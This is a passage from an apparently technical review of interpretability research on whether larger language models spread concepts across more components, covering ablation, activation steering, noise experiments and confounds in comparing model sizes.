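The circuits were otherwise similar. Models with at least 160 million parameters used the same main types of head for the name task, although Pythia-160M lacked one type that the larger models had. The heads that act directly on the names accounted for more than 70 percent of the measured effect in every model. Larger models therefore seem to use much the same method with more parts, at least on a task this simple.

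Tigges and colleagues report that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name. But in the compensation experiments on Pythia-410M, such heads lowered the right name's logit. The difference may arise because Tigges and colleagues analyzed in detail only heads whose removal reduced the margin, which excludes any head that mainly suppressed the right name.

Individual attention heads can change roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head stopped copying the right name after about 30 billion tokens of training. Later, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that function just as another head gained it. Performance stayed roughly stable through such changes. In larger models, the set of components in a circuit tended to change less. These role changes show that training can move a function to another head, but not that another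 head would take over if someone ablated the original in a finished model.

### Noise in Llama and Qwen models

Zhang and colleagues tested eight Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided each model's layers into early, middle and late groups at the points where its activations and attention patterns changed most. They then added random noise to every layer in one group and measured how much this changed five properties of the output, such as coherence and variety of vocabulary.

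The table shows their measure of brittleness, the total relative change divided by the number of layers in the group. Each row compares a smaller model with a larger one from the same generation.

| Models compared | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B → 13B | 0.402 → 1.479 | 0.338 → 0.005 | 0.022 → 0.293 |
| Llama-3, 8B → 70B | 0.157 → 0.090 | 0.038 → 0.053 | 0.006 → 0.547 |
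| Qwen1.5, 7B → 14B | 0.043 → 0.012 | 0.214 → 0.430 | 0.171 → 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 14B | 0.137 → 0.003 | 0.070 → 0.127 | 0.016 → 0.098 |

Brittleness rises with size in seven of the twelve comparisons and falls in five. Early layers become less brittle in three of the four pairs, while middle and late layers each become more brittle in three. If larger models were generally more robust to damage, brittleness should fall in most of the comparisons.

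Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to model family, noting that the early layers of Llama-2-13B are 493 times as brittle as those of Qwen2.5-14B. But these are the two most extreme of the eight models, and even within the Qwen2.5 family, the early layers of the 7B model are 46 times as brittle as those of the 14B model. They are also more brittle than those of Llama-3-70B, so the families overlap. The paper reports almost no correlation between model size and where the boundaries between the groups lie, but that result doesn't measure how brittle the layers are.

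The boundaries between the layer groups are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues resampled their data, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the boundaries were at least 17 layers wide in seven of the eight models. In both Qwen1.5 models, the early group contains only one layer.

The noise was also the same absolute size in every model, before an adjustment for the number of layers in the group, so it disturbs models with small activations more. Random noise damages everything a layer encodes at once, so the experiment measures how fragile the layers are in general. A model could withstand the noise well and still store a particular concept in only one place.

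## Whether larger models need stronger interventions

Unlike random noise, steering targets one concept, by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here v is usually the difference between the two class averages, kept at its full length, and α is the multiplier. At α = 1, the push is as long as that difference.

Steering is relevant to the hypothesis because intervening at one layer might change the answer less if the model writes the concept at many layers. The later layers would still add their own unchanged contributions.

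However, steering does not remove the concept. In the earlier three-coordinate example, sentences with the concept averaged 6.4 along its direction and sentences without it averaged 1.4. Adding 5 moves these averages to 11.4 and 6.4, so the gap is still 5, and a probe separates the classes as well as before if its threshold is also raised by 5. Directional ablation would set both averages to 0.

Steering can also succeed where removal fails. If a model has two copies of a concept and later layers respond to either one, strengthening one copy is enough to trigger the behavior, but deleting one leaves the other to produce it. A model that is easy to steer may therefore still store the concept redundantly.

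### Two comparisons of Llama models

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions that offered one answer refusing a harmful request and one complying with it. At each layer, they averaged the differences between the activations for the two answers, then rescaled the result to the average length of the individual differences. They added or subtracted this vector at one layer at a time, without varying its multiplier, and recorded how often the model chose to refuse.

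Steering worked best about 40 percent of the way through each model, which is around layer 13 of 32, layer 16 of 40 and layer 32 of 80. The largest effect at each size shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarized it with a curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 21 percentage points for the 7B model, 9 for 13B and 8 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the next fivefold increase in size lowers the figure by only about one more point. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit three declining points almost regardless of the underlying trend, so this one is little guide to other model sizes.

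Ali and colleagues suspect that the additional layers of a larger model "drown out" the push, but they did not test this.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the steering multiplier from −10 to 10. They steered Llama 3 8B at layer 15 and Llama 3 70B at layer 29, the best layer for each, and averaged the results over behaviors such as honesty, agreeableness and seeking power. Steering made the intended answer more common at multipliers between 0 and 2 in the 8B model and between 0 and 6 in the 70B model. Both models reached the same peak, and the larger model's curve looked like the smaller one's stretched over a wider range of multipliers.

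This could explain the Llama 2 result. If the larger model needs three times the multiplier for the same effect, a multiplier of 1 affects it only as much as a multiplier of one third affects the smaller model. A study that used only a multiplier of 1 would find weaker steering in the larger model, even if a larger multiplier would have steered it just as well. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Llama 2, and the two studies used different models and behaviors.

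### How large a push is

Adding a vector of the same length can have a weaker effect in a larger model if that model's activations are longer. Suppose the added vector has length 10, and activations have length 50 in a small model and 200 in a large one. The vector is then 20 percent of the activation's length in the small model but only 5 percent in the large one. Llama models rescale activations to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer, so those layers receive a much weaker signal from the vector in the large model. To reach 20 percent there, the vector would need a length of 40.

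Researchers can instead measure the push against the distance between the class averages, and the two measures can disagree:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 50 | 200 |
| Distance between the class averages | 20 | 5 |
| Push of 10 as a share of the activation | 20% | 5% |
| Push of 10 in class differences | 0.5 | 2 |

The large model's push was a quarter of the small model's by the first measure and four times the small model's by the second. If both models then changed their answers equally often, the large model would look easier to steer by the first measure and harder by the second.

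The class difference is the better unit for testing the hypothesis, because it shows whether changing a concept by its natural amount changes the answer. It corresponds to the dose in the experiments on true-or-false verdicts. The activation's length is more useful for predicting side effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divided the length of the push by the average length of the activations at that layer, for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Larger ratios went with a larger rise in prediction loss on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82).

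Hao and colleagues did not rescale v, so their multiplier is already in units of class differences, and longer activations in the 70B model do not fully explain the stretched curve. The Llama 2 study is harder to interpret because the same multiplier could stand for a different number of class differences at each model size. The average length of the individual differences is at least the length of their average, and the gap is larger when the individual differences point in more varied directions.

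### The cost of a stronger push

A developer can raise the multiplier only so far to steer a larger model, because stronger steering eventually damages the text. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) covers 50 behaviors and reports that the target trait first becomes stronger and then weaker as the multiplier rises. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering in Qwen2.5-7B tends to bring out more of the target concept, but past a certain point the model writes less fluently and follows instructions less well.

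Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models withstand this damage better. They had a language model rate the coherence of answers to 540 new questions, and the ratings fell much faster for the 8B model than for the 70B model as steering grew stronger. However, the rater was Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two models tested. Steering also had no clear effect on the intended behaviors in these answers, so the ratings compare only its side effects.

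Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, suggest the opposite. At a multiplier of 2, with vectors computed from 55 examples, the 70B model's score fell by 7.4 percent relative to its unsteered score, while the 8B model's rose by 3.2 percent. The 70B model lost accuracy with every number of examples they tried, from 1 to 89. A multiplier of 2 is well within the range in which steering worked on the 70B model, so its other abilities may be impaired even when its text is coherent.

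Raj accounted for this trade-off when choosing the multiplier. He steered seven behaviors in both directions in each of the four models, first choosing the layer where steering changed the behavior most. He then chose the multiplier between −2 and 2 that changed it most without lowering accuracy on any of three benchmarks by more than a set limit. To be cautious, he applied the limit to the lower end of each benchmark's confidence interval.

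With a budget of 1 percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases. On new questions, only 9 of the other 24 settings still worked and stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 did, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

Even these settings reduced performance outside the three benchmarks. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

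The four models are too close in size to show a trend, but they show how much steering can vary between models of similar size. Across the settings Raj selected, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 16.8 percentage points in Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. This drop of about half is nearly as large as the one between Llama 2 7B and 13B on Ali and colleagues' curve. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found similarly uneven results. Many of the models did not improve at all. Someone comparing only two or three models could easily mistake such differences for an effect of size.

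An intervention's settings also affect how well it works on larger models. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which introduces a method for steering honesty, reports that larger models were harder to steer with the default settings. After a search for better settings, the method worked on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B.

### Steering models with 65 and 70 billion parameters

In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) steered the original LLaMA models, at four sizes, toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They steered many attention heads at once, along several directions, and more strongly when a head's activation looked less truthful. The prompts also contained solved examples. The table gives scores in percent before and after steering. The last column multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

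| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 |

Truthfulness rose by 14.2 points in the largest model and 11.0 in the smallest, so this measure shows no sign of growing resistance. The combined score, however, rose by 7.1 points at 7B but only 1.6 at 65B. The scores imply that the share of informative answers from LLaMA-65B fell from 84 to 70 percent. Wang and colleagues report that, without solved examples in the prompt, larger models more often reply that they have no comment, which is truthful but useless. They conclude that steering on its own does not scale well beyond 7 billion parameters. On this task, then, larger models can appear resistant because they respond to steering with less informative answers,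 even though it makes them more truthful.

Gains in a large model may also be small because the model has little room to improve. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B by 1.1 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 0.6 on COPA and 1.8 on WinoGrande. On COPA, their method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B by 12 points, from 70.8 to 82.8 percent. But the 70B model started at 98.6 percent, with only seven of the 500 questions wrong, and steering reduced its errors from seven to four. Steering therefore reduced errors by 43 percent in the 70B model and 41 percent in the 7B model, though three questions are far too few for a firm comparison.

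For each task, Feng and colleagues chose and rescaled at most 100 individual coordinates inside attention heads or MLP layers. They showed that a small intervention can still improve a 70B model's answers, but their experiment does not test a push along one concept direction.

A model can also resist steering by correcting itself partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability although the steering continued.

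McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the intervention's strength for each direction so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 in every model. This matches the models by the intervention's effect instead of its strength. Llama-3.3-70B then restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and for Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The 27B model's low rate is evidence against a simple trend with size, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

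When Llama-3.3-70B was given the off-topic openings without any steering, it corrected itself even more often, in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases. Its own off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger restarts, and spare copies of the original topic are not needed to explain them. The cause of the improvement after a restart is less clear. On-topic text of the same length, written without steering, accounted for only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from a response inside the network.

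### Wider spread or a different scale

The strongest sign of resistance in larger models is the stretched curve in Llama 3, because its multiplier is measured in class differences. Spreading a concept across layers could produce that curve. Suppose the 8B model writes a concept at one layer, while the 70B model writes it in equal parts at three. If a researcher steers the 70B model just after the first of those layers, one class difference is only a third of the concept's eventual effect, so the same change in the answer takes three times the multiplier needed in the 8B model.

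But the same curve would appear without any spread of the concept if the 70B model were more confident in its answers. Hao and colleagues counted how often the answer changed, not how far the margin moved. As with the causal robustness margin, an answer with three times the margin can need an intervention three times as strong, however many sites support it. A vector that matches the concept less well in the larger model would also need a higher multiplier.

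The equal peaks are more informative because they show that pushing along one direction at one layer can change the 70B model's answers as much as the 8B model's, though the 70B model needs a stronger push. That weighs against the idea that larger models spread these behaviors too widely for any single push to control them, but it doesn't show whether deleting the same direction would remove the behaviors.

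## What can fake a trend with model size

Models of different sizes differ in width and depth, and often in training data and attention design. Each difference can change how much an ablation seems to remove, even if the models spread the concept equally widely. Some make larger models look harder to edit, and others easier.

### Random controls that shrink with width

Researchers often delete a concept direction and a random direction, then report how many times stronger the concept's effect is. That ratio grows with the model's width for purely arithmetic reasons, because a random direction overlaps less with the concept direction in a wider model. In a stream with d coordinates, a random unit vector's squared overlaps with d perpendicular directions add up to 1. The concept direction can be one of those d, and none is favored, so the squared overlap with it averages 1/d. That average is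 0.13 percent at a width of 768 and 0.02 percent at 5,120.

Suppose a random deletion lowers separation by exactly this amount, and deleting the concept direction lowers it by two thirds at both widths. The ratio of the second drop to the first is then about 510 in the narrower model and 3,400 in the wider one, although the concept is equally easy to delete in both.

The 29 models that Henry tested, with widths from 512 to 5,120, follow this pattern closely. On logarithmic scales, the ratio rises with width at a slope of 1.015, so doubling the width roughly doubles the ratio. In an earlier version of his paper, Henry took a high ratio in Gemma-2 as a sign that the model encodes concepts more precisely, but he has since withdrawn that interpretation.

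Reporting the two effects separately avoids the problem. Henry also counts how often the concept direction has a stronger effect than all ten random directions, which it did in all 472 combinations of model and concept. This shows that the direction matters, but it can't show a trend with size because the rate is 100 percent for every model.

### Directions estimated from too few examples

When a concept survives an ablation, the researcher may have deleted the wrong direction. To check for this, Henry split his sentence pairs in half, computed the concept direction from each half, and took the cosine between the two directions. It averaged 0.970 across seven models from six families, but only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B.

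A cosine of 0.760 between the two halves is low enough that deleting the direction leaves much of the concept in place. If the errors in the two halves are random and independent, the direction computed from all 250 pairs has a squared cosine of about 0.86 with the true direction. Deleting it then leaves about 37 percent of the true distance between the class averages, compared with about 12 percent in the other seven models.

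On new sentence pairs, deleting the estimated direction lowered a probe's AUC from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2 but left it at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. Without the split-half check, this result would suggest that Gemma-2-2B has many spare copies of the concept. Henry attributes the gap to how much the differences between paired sentences vary. They occupy an effective 20 to 78 directions in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3 to 14 in other model families, so averaging them needs more data. He estimates from a fitted curve that Gemma-2-2B needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction, but he has not tested whether deleting that direction would then remove the concept.

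If larger models need more examples, a study that uses 250 pairs for every model will appear to show that concepts get harder to delete with size. Nobody knows yet whether larger models do need more, because the seven models with good split-half agreement all have roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer. Sample size has already changed the result for one larger model, OPT-6.7B, which seemed to be an exception to a general pattern in Henry's data. It followed the pattern for only 7 of 17 concepts with fewer than 250 pairs, but for 13 with 250 pairs. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the split-half check at every model size and adding pairs until the agreement is similar.

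### Fewer layers left to rebuild the concept

The later an ablation happens, the fewer layers remain that could write the concept again before the researcher measures it. If a researcher ablates both models 40 percent of the way through, a 24-layer model has about 14 layers left and an 80-layer model has 48. If each remaining layer restores a little of the concept, the deeper model recovers more of it, even if neither model contained a spare copy at the time of the ablation.

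The pattern that OPT-6.7B seemed to break was largely an effect of depth. Henry divided each model's layers into stretches at the dips in a concept's separation. He compared ablating the concept at each stretch's peak with ablating it just after the stretch ends, where he expected the concept's direction to have stopped changing. The later ablation removed more separation in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69.2 percent).

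To find out whether the settled direction or the later position was responsible, he compared his chosen layers with others meant to be at a similar depth. His layers won 94.5 percent of these comparisons, but the test was unfair because he ablated an average of 2.57 chosen layers against only one comparison layer. His layers were also deeper, on average 64 percent of the way through the model, against 36 percent for the comparison layers. When he matched both the number of layers and their depths, his layers won only 263 of 493 comparisons (53.3 percent), which is close to chance (p = 0.456).

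A comparison between model sizes needs the same matching, but it can't match both relative depth and the number of remaining layers when the models have different numbers of layers. Ten layers before the end is 58 percent of the way through a 24-layer model and 88 percent of the way through an 80-layer one. Researchers can run the comparison both ways and check whether the trend appears in both.

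Even the choice of which stretch to report can reverse a trend. When Henry uses each concept's shallowest stretch, the average relative depth of the layer after it falls from 0.627 in Pythia-70M to 0.412 in Pythia-12B. When he uses the most prominent stretch, the average rises from 0.725 to 0.874.

### Families that stand in for sizes

If a study takes its small models from one family and its large models from another, a difference between the families can look like an effect of size. Suppose deleting a direction removes 70 percent of a concept in every model of the first family and 50 percent in every model of the second. Larger models will seem harder to edit, even though size makes no difference within either family.

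Henry once reported a threshold at 400 to 500 million parameters, below which ablating after a stretch was less often better than ablating at its peak. In his 29 models, the later ablation was better in 47 percent of cases below 500 million parameters, 80 percent between 500 million and 3 billion, and 72 percent above that. The seven smallest models show where the low figure comes from:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Concepts for which the later ablation was better |
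|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 41% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 | 6% |
| OPT-125M | 125M | 12 | 82% |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 29% |
| OPT-350M | 350M | 24 | 76% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 6% |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 88% |

GPT-2 and OPT-125M have the same number of layers and are almost the same size, yet they lie near opposite ends of the range. In the two GPT-2 models, the later ablation often increased separation (for 12 and 10 of the 17 concepts). This happened in no other model, and Henry does not know why. Without these two models, the figure for the smallest group rises from 47 to 64 percent, and Henry has withdrawn the threshold.

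Henry has also withdrawn a claim about attention design. In standard attention, every head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where a head attends and what it copies. Grouped-query attention saves memory by sharing each set of keys and values among several heads. In Henry's original set of 23 models, the later ablation was better for most concepts in 11 of 13 standard models but only 2 of 7 grouped-query models. The other three models were outside the comparison. A split at least this strong in that direction would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.022). With 29 models, the counts were 13 of 17 standard models and 6 of 9 grouped-query models, and the split was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.462).

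The additional models explain only part of this change, since p would have been 0.063 if the original 20 models had kept their results. The rest came from three models whose verdicts changed when Henry remeasured them with the same number of sentence pairs. Pythia-160M also fell from 59 to 29 percent between the two measurements, and he could not determine why because the new files had overwritten the old ones. A single measurement of each model is therefore a weak basis for any trend.

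Attention design matters for comparisons of size because it can change within a model family. Ali and colleagues found that steering weakened with size across the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, but Meta used grouped-query attention in the 70B version and standard attention in the other two.

Differences between model families can also look like a trend with size. According to Henry, a concept direction persists through the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, so deleting it at any one of those layers has a similar effect. In Qwen and Gemma models, the choice of layer matters more. He calls the first pattern redundant encoding, but the models that show it are also older, so he cannot separate it from other differences between generations. Someone who compared small Pythia models with large Qwen models might conclude that redundancy declines with size.

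Comparing sizes within one family removes much of this problem, and repeating the comparison in a second family shows whether the result holds beyond the first. Measuring each model several times would show how large a difference between sizes must be to exceed measurement noise.

### Tools that work better in some models

Activation patching works better in some models than in others. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this with school mathematics problems that a model solved without typos but failed with them. They copied activations from the clean run into the run with typos. Copying them at every layer at once should restore nearly all the correct answers, since it replaces the damaged activations throughout the network.

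The full patch restored 100 percent of the failures in Phi-3.5, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 90 percent in Llama-3-8B, but only 67 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 60 percent in Gemma-2-9B. It restored 85 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. Labiosa and colleagues treat single-layer results as reliable only if the full patch restores at least 80 percent.

Without such a gate, the two Qwen models could show a false trend. Suppose that in each model, patching one layer fixes 80 percent of the failures that the full patch fixes. Patching that layer would then fix 54 percent of all failures in the 7B model and 68 percent in the 14B model, so the larger model would seem to depend more on a single layer. Dividing each figure by the share of failures that the full patch fixes corrects this.

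In Qwen2.5-14B, even replacing activations with random noise fixed 20.5 percent of the failures, for reasons Labiosa and colleagues do not explain. Patching clean activations into the last layer fixed 26.2 percent, so most of that apparent success may not come from the clean activations. A fair comparison measures where each result lies between the random-noise floor and the full-patch ceiling.

Scoring can also favor some models. In an earlier experiment, Labiosa and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to help Phi-3.5 with noisy problems, and accuracy seemed to rise by 7.3 percentage points. But they limited answers to 100 tokens and scored any unfinished solution as empty, which rewarded shorter answers. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same weights lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. If models of different sizes write solutions of different lengths, a tight limit could create or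 hide a trend with model size.

Using the same training settings for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. At the learning rate that Labiosa and colleagues used throughout, the extra weights lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy in every placement, by up to 19.4 points. When they retrained the weights in one placement at a lower rate, accuracy rose by 0.13 points.

### Models too large to test

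Memory limits exclude the largest models, which matter most for testing the hypothesis. Henry could not load Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B or Falcon-40B, so his results stop at 14 billion parameters.

A steady trend is harder to detect over a shorter range of model sizes, because it produces smaller differences relative to the variation between models. A short range can also hide a change that occurs only above a certain size. If Gupta and colleagues had run out of memory after Pythia-1.4B, they would have found full compensation at every size they tested and missed the sharp drop at 2.8 billion parameters.

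A study can also miss a real trend. Across 26 models, Henry found a correlation of only 0.11 between model size and how often a concept's separation has several peaks across the layers. But the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.47, so the data are also compatible with a moderate increase with model size.

Researchers can report the range of model sizes they tested and limit their conclusions to it. If they can test only a few large models, it helps to choose them from a family that also includes small ones, so that the large models extend an existing series.

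### Capability and ceiling effects

Larger models are usually better at the task, which can create a false trend with size in an ablation study. A small model that cannot do the task, such as Pythia-70M on the name task, may have no concept to delete. A large model may encode the concept so clearly that deleting half of it barely lowers accuracy.

A large model can look more resistant to ablation than a small one even when both lose the same share of the separation between classes. Suppose the class averages lie 6 standard deviations apart along the concept direction in the large model and 3 apart in the small one. If activations are normally distributed, the best threshold classifies 99.9 percent of examples correctly in the large model and 93.3 percent in the small one. An ablation that halves both distances lowers accuracy by about 7 points in the large model and 16 in the small one.

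Probes often start with perfect scores. Across six models, Henry trained logistic-regression probes on 400 examples with 2,048 to 2,560 coordinates each, and 67 percent of the probes separated new examples perfectly. Researchers can avoid this ceiling by measuring separation or the output margin. When comparing behavior, they can use only questions that every model answers correctly and with similar margins.

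### Training data and model shape

Models of different sizes can be at different stages of training even when they are trained on the same data. The Pythia models were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 730 tokens per parameter for Pythia-410M but 25 for Pythia-12B. If components become more specialized over training, the larger model may differ because it is at an earlier stage rather than because it is larger. Researchers can check this with the published checkpoints from earlier in training by comparing models after equal numbers of tokens, then comparing an early checkpoint of a large model with a later one of a small model that predicts text equally well.

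Models in the same family are sometimes trained differently. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to imitate the predictions of a larger model, but trained the 27B version on text in the usual way. That difference could partly explain why the country representation is clearer in Gemma-2-27B.

Depth and width usually grow together, but Pythia-1B has only 16 layers, while the smaller Pythia-410M has 24. In the compensation results, the drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters coincides with an increase from 24 to 32 layers, so the experiment does not show whether depth or total size is responsible.

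Comparing models of equal depth can help separate the effect of size from that of depth. Labiosa and colleagues measured how far typos and similar noise shift a model's activations, then divided the average shift in the deepest third of the layers by that in the shallowest third. The ratio rose from 1.59 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 2.90 in the 7B model and 4.10 in the 14B model. The 1.5B and 7B models have 28 layers each, so depth cannot explain the first increase. It might explain the second, because the 14B model has 48 layers. The ratio measures sensitivity to noisy text rather than the spread of a concept, but the same comparison would work for ablations.

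### Instruction tuning, experts and precision

Developers often publish both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version tuned to follow instructions. Tuning can change how a model uses a concept, so a comparison across sizes should include only one kind. Labiosa and colleagues compared four tuned models with the base version of Gemma-2-9B. Gemma was the only one of the five with a clear tendency for patching to help most in the layers that noise disturbed most. This could be because it wasn't tuned to follow instructions, because of its architecture, or because it responded weakly to full patching.

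In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which Henry left out, has about 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. Either number could reasonably count as its size, and a trend may depend on which one is used. Silencing one expert also has no direct effect on tokens that the router doesn't send to it. A researcher can avoid mistaking this for redundancy by counting only the tokens that would have used the expert.

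Researchers also save memory by storing numbers with fewer digits, which large models are more likely to require. Henry ran every model in bfloat16, a format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, this format can represent only even numbers. If a concept changes a coordinate from 300 to 300.8, rounding removes the change, but a change from 3 to 3.8 is preserved almost exactly. Larger activations can therefore lose more detail even when every model uses the same format. Running the smaller models at both high and low precision shows how much of an apparent trend comes from rounding.

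### Activations outside their natural range

Deleting a direction, which means setting the activation's component along it to zero, can move activations far outside the range the model normally produces. Suppose the class averages along a concept direction are −1 and 1 in a small model, and 29 and 31 in a large one. The classes are equally far apart in both models, but deleting the direction moves the averages by 1 in the small model and by about 30 in the large one. The large model may then fail because of the extreme input, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it relied more heavily on the concept.

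Normalization can add to the damage by enlarging whatever remains in the shortened stream. Mean ablation, which keeps the overall average m in place, avoids most of this:

h' = h − ((h − m)·u)u

In the example, both averages in the large model now move by 1, to 30, which still removes the difference between the classes. Researchers can also compare each edited activation with the natural activations nearest to it. As a control, they can add a random displacement of the same length as the edit. If the random displacement does as much damage as the edit, the loss of the concept is probably not the cause.

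Ablating at several layers can push activations further from their natural range with each edit, and a deeper model has more layers to edit. Recomputing each direction after the earlier ablations would at least keep the later directions accurate, but Henry has not yet run that version.

### Directions that work through an unused route

Intervening on a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

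Suppose an MLP layer contains two neurons. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. The concept doesn't affect the answer through either neuron, so patching the whole layer from one text to another has no effect.

Now suppose a researcher patches only the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, copying its content from a text with the concept, where the neurons are (1, 0), to one without it, where they are (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, and the answer may change. Deleting v also disturbs the second neuron, turning (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The patch works only by activating a pathway that ordinary text leaves unused, even though the direction seems to control the concept.

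Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained a direction inside an MLP layer to change the model's answer when patched, and it lost most of its effect once they removed the part that the layer's output matrix ignores. In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even explanations most researchers would accept can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples in real models came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions. Both sides accept that the patches changed the output, but they disagree about whether the resulting explanation is misleading.

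A wider model gives a search more opportunities to find such a direction, which could distort comparisons between sizes. In the standard design, an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so its output matrix maps at least three independent directions to zero for every coordinate of the stream. This gives at least 2,304 directions at a width of 768 and 15,360 at a width of 5,120. A search might therefore find an effective single direction more easily in a larger model, which would make its concepts look less spread out than they are.

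The difference between class averages avoids the problem in the two-neuron example. The second neuron has the same average in both classes, so the difference points only along the first neuron. Patching along it has no effect, which is the correct result. For directions found by training, researchers can remove the part that the output matrix maps to zero and test again, or check whether patching the whole component also has an effect. They can also run the same search with shuffled concept labels at every model size. If the search still succeeds more often in wider models, the extra success comes from the search and not from the concept.

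## A comparison that would test the claim

Gupta and colleagues matched the damage across six model sizes, but on only one task. Henry covered 29 models and 17 concepts and scored separation rather than the models' answers. A test of the hypothesis would match the damage across many models and concepts, score the models' answers, and include deletions of several sites at once.

### Models and repeated training runs

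The experiment needs several model families with at least four sizes each, since a trend across only two or three sizes can easily arise by chance. Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 all qualify. Researchers would use only base models and run them all at the same numerical precision to keep other differences small.

Most model families contain a single training run per size, so a difference between two sizes could be due to chance. The best resource for measuring this chance variation is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, each size has ten runs, which differ only in their random starting weights and in how the training text was shuffled and packed.

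Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. On multiple-choice questions, their agreement with the original run settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the ten 410M runs went wrong during training and finished clearly less accurate than the other eight. A researcher with only one run per size could have ended up with one of those two and attributed its lower accuracy to model size.

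These runs stop at 410 million parameters, so they can't show whether the drop in compensation between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B would recur in a second training run. Researchers could use them to measure how much two small models of equal size differ in redundancy, and a trend smaller than that difference is weak evidence. According to van der Wal and colleagues, other researchers have released 25 runs of BERT at one size and ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes. A set of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters also exists but is not public.

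### Concepts that every model uses

The comparison should include only concepts that every model relies on. To check this, a researcher can take pairs of sentences that differ in the concept, copy the activations along its direction from one sentence to the other at every layer, and see whether the output margin shifts to match. The check has to cover all layers at once because requiring a single ablation to have an effect would exclude the redundant concepts the experiment is meant to find.

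Grammatical concepts are good candidates because small models learn them. In the Pythia runs, probes could read parts of speech and the links between words about equally efficiently at all five sizes, although the probes' accuracy rose with size. Sentiment and the names of people and places were easier to read in the models above 100 million parameters. Several standard benchmarks are unsuitable because none of the five sizes scores better than chance on them.

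### Estimating the direction again after each deletion

For each model and concept, the researcher computes the concept direction at every layer, deletes it at one layer at a time, and records the loss at each. Testing only the layer where a probe is most accurate can miss the effect. Jiang trained models to track nested brackets, and in a Pythia model whose last layer is 11, deletion did the most damage at layer 7. At the last layer, where the probe was most accurate, deletion had almost no effect. He also warns that when several layers have similar probe scores, the best one can change with the random seed, and the measured drop then depends more on the layer than on the model.

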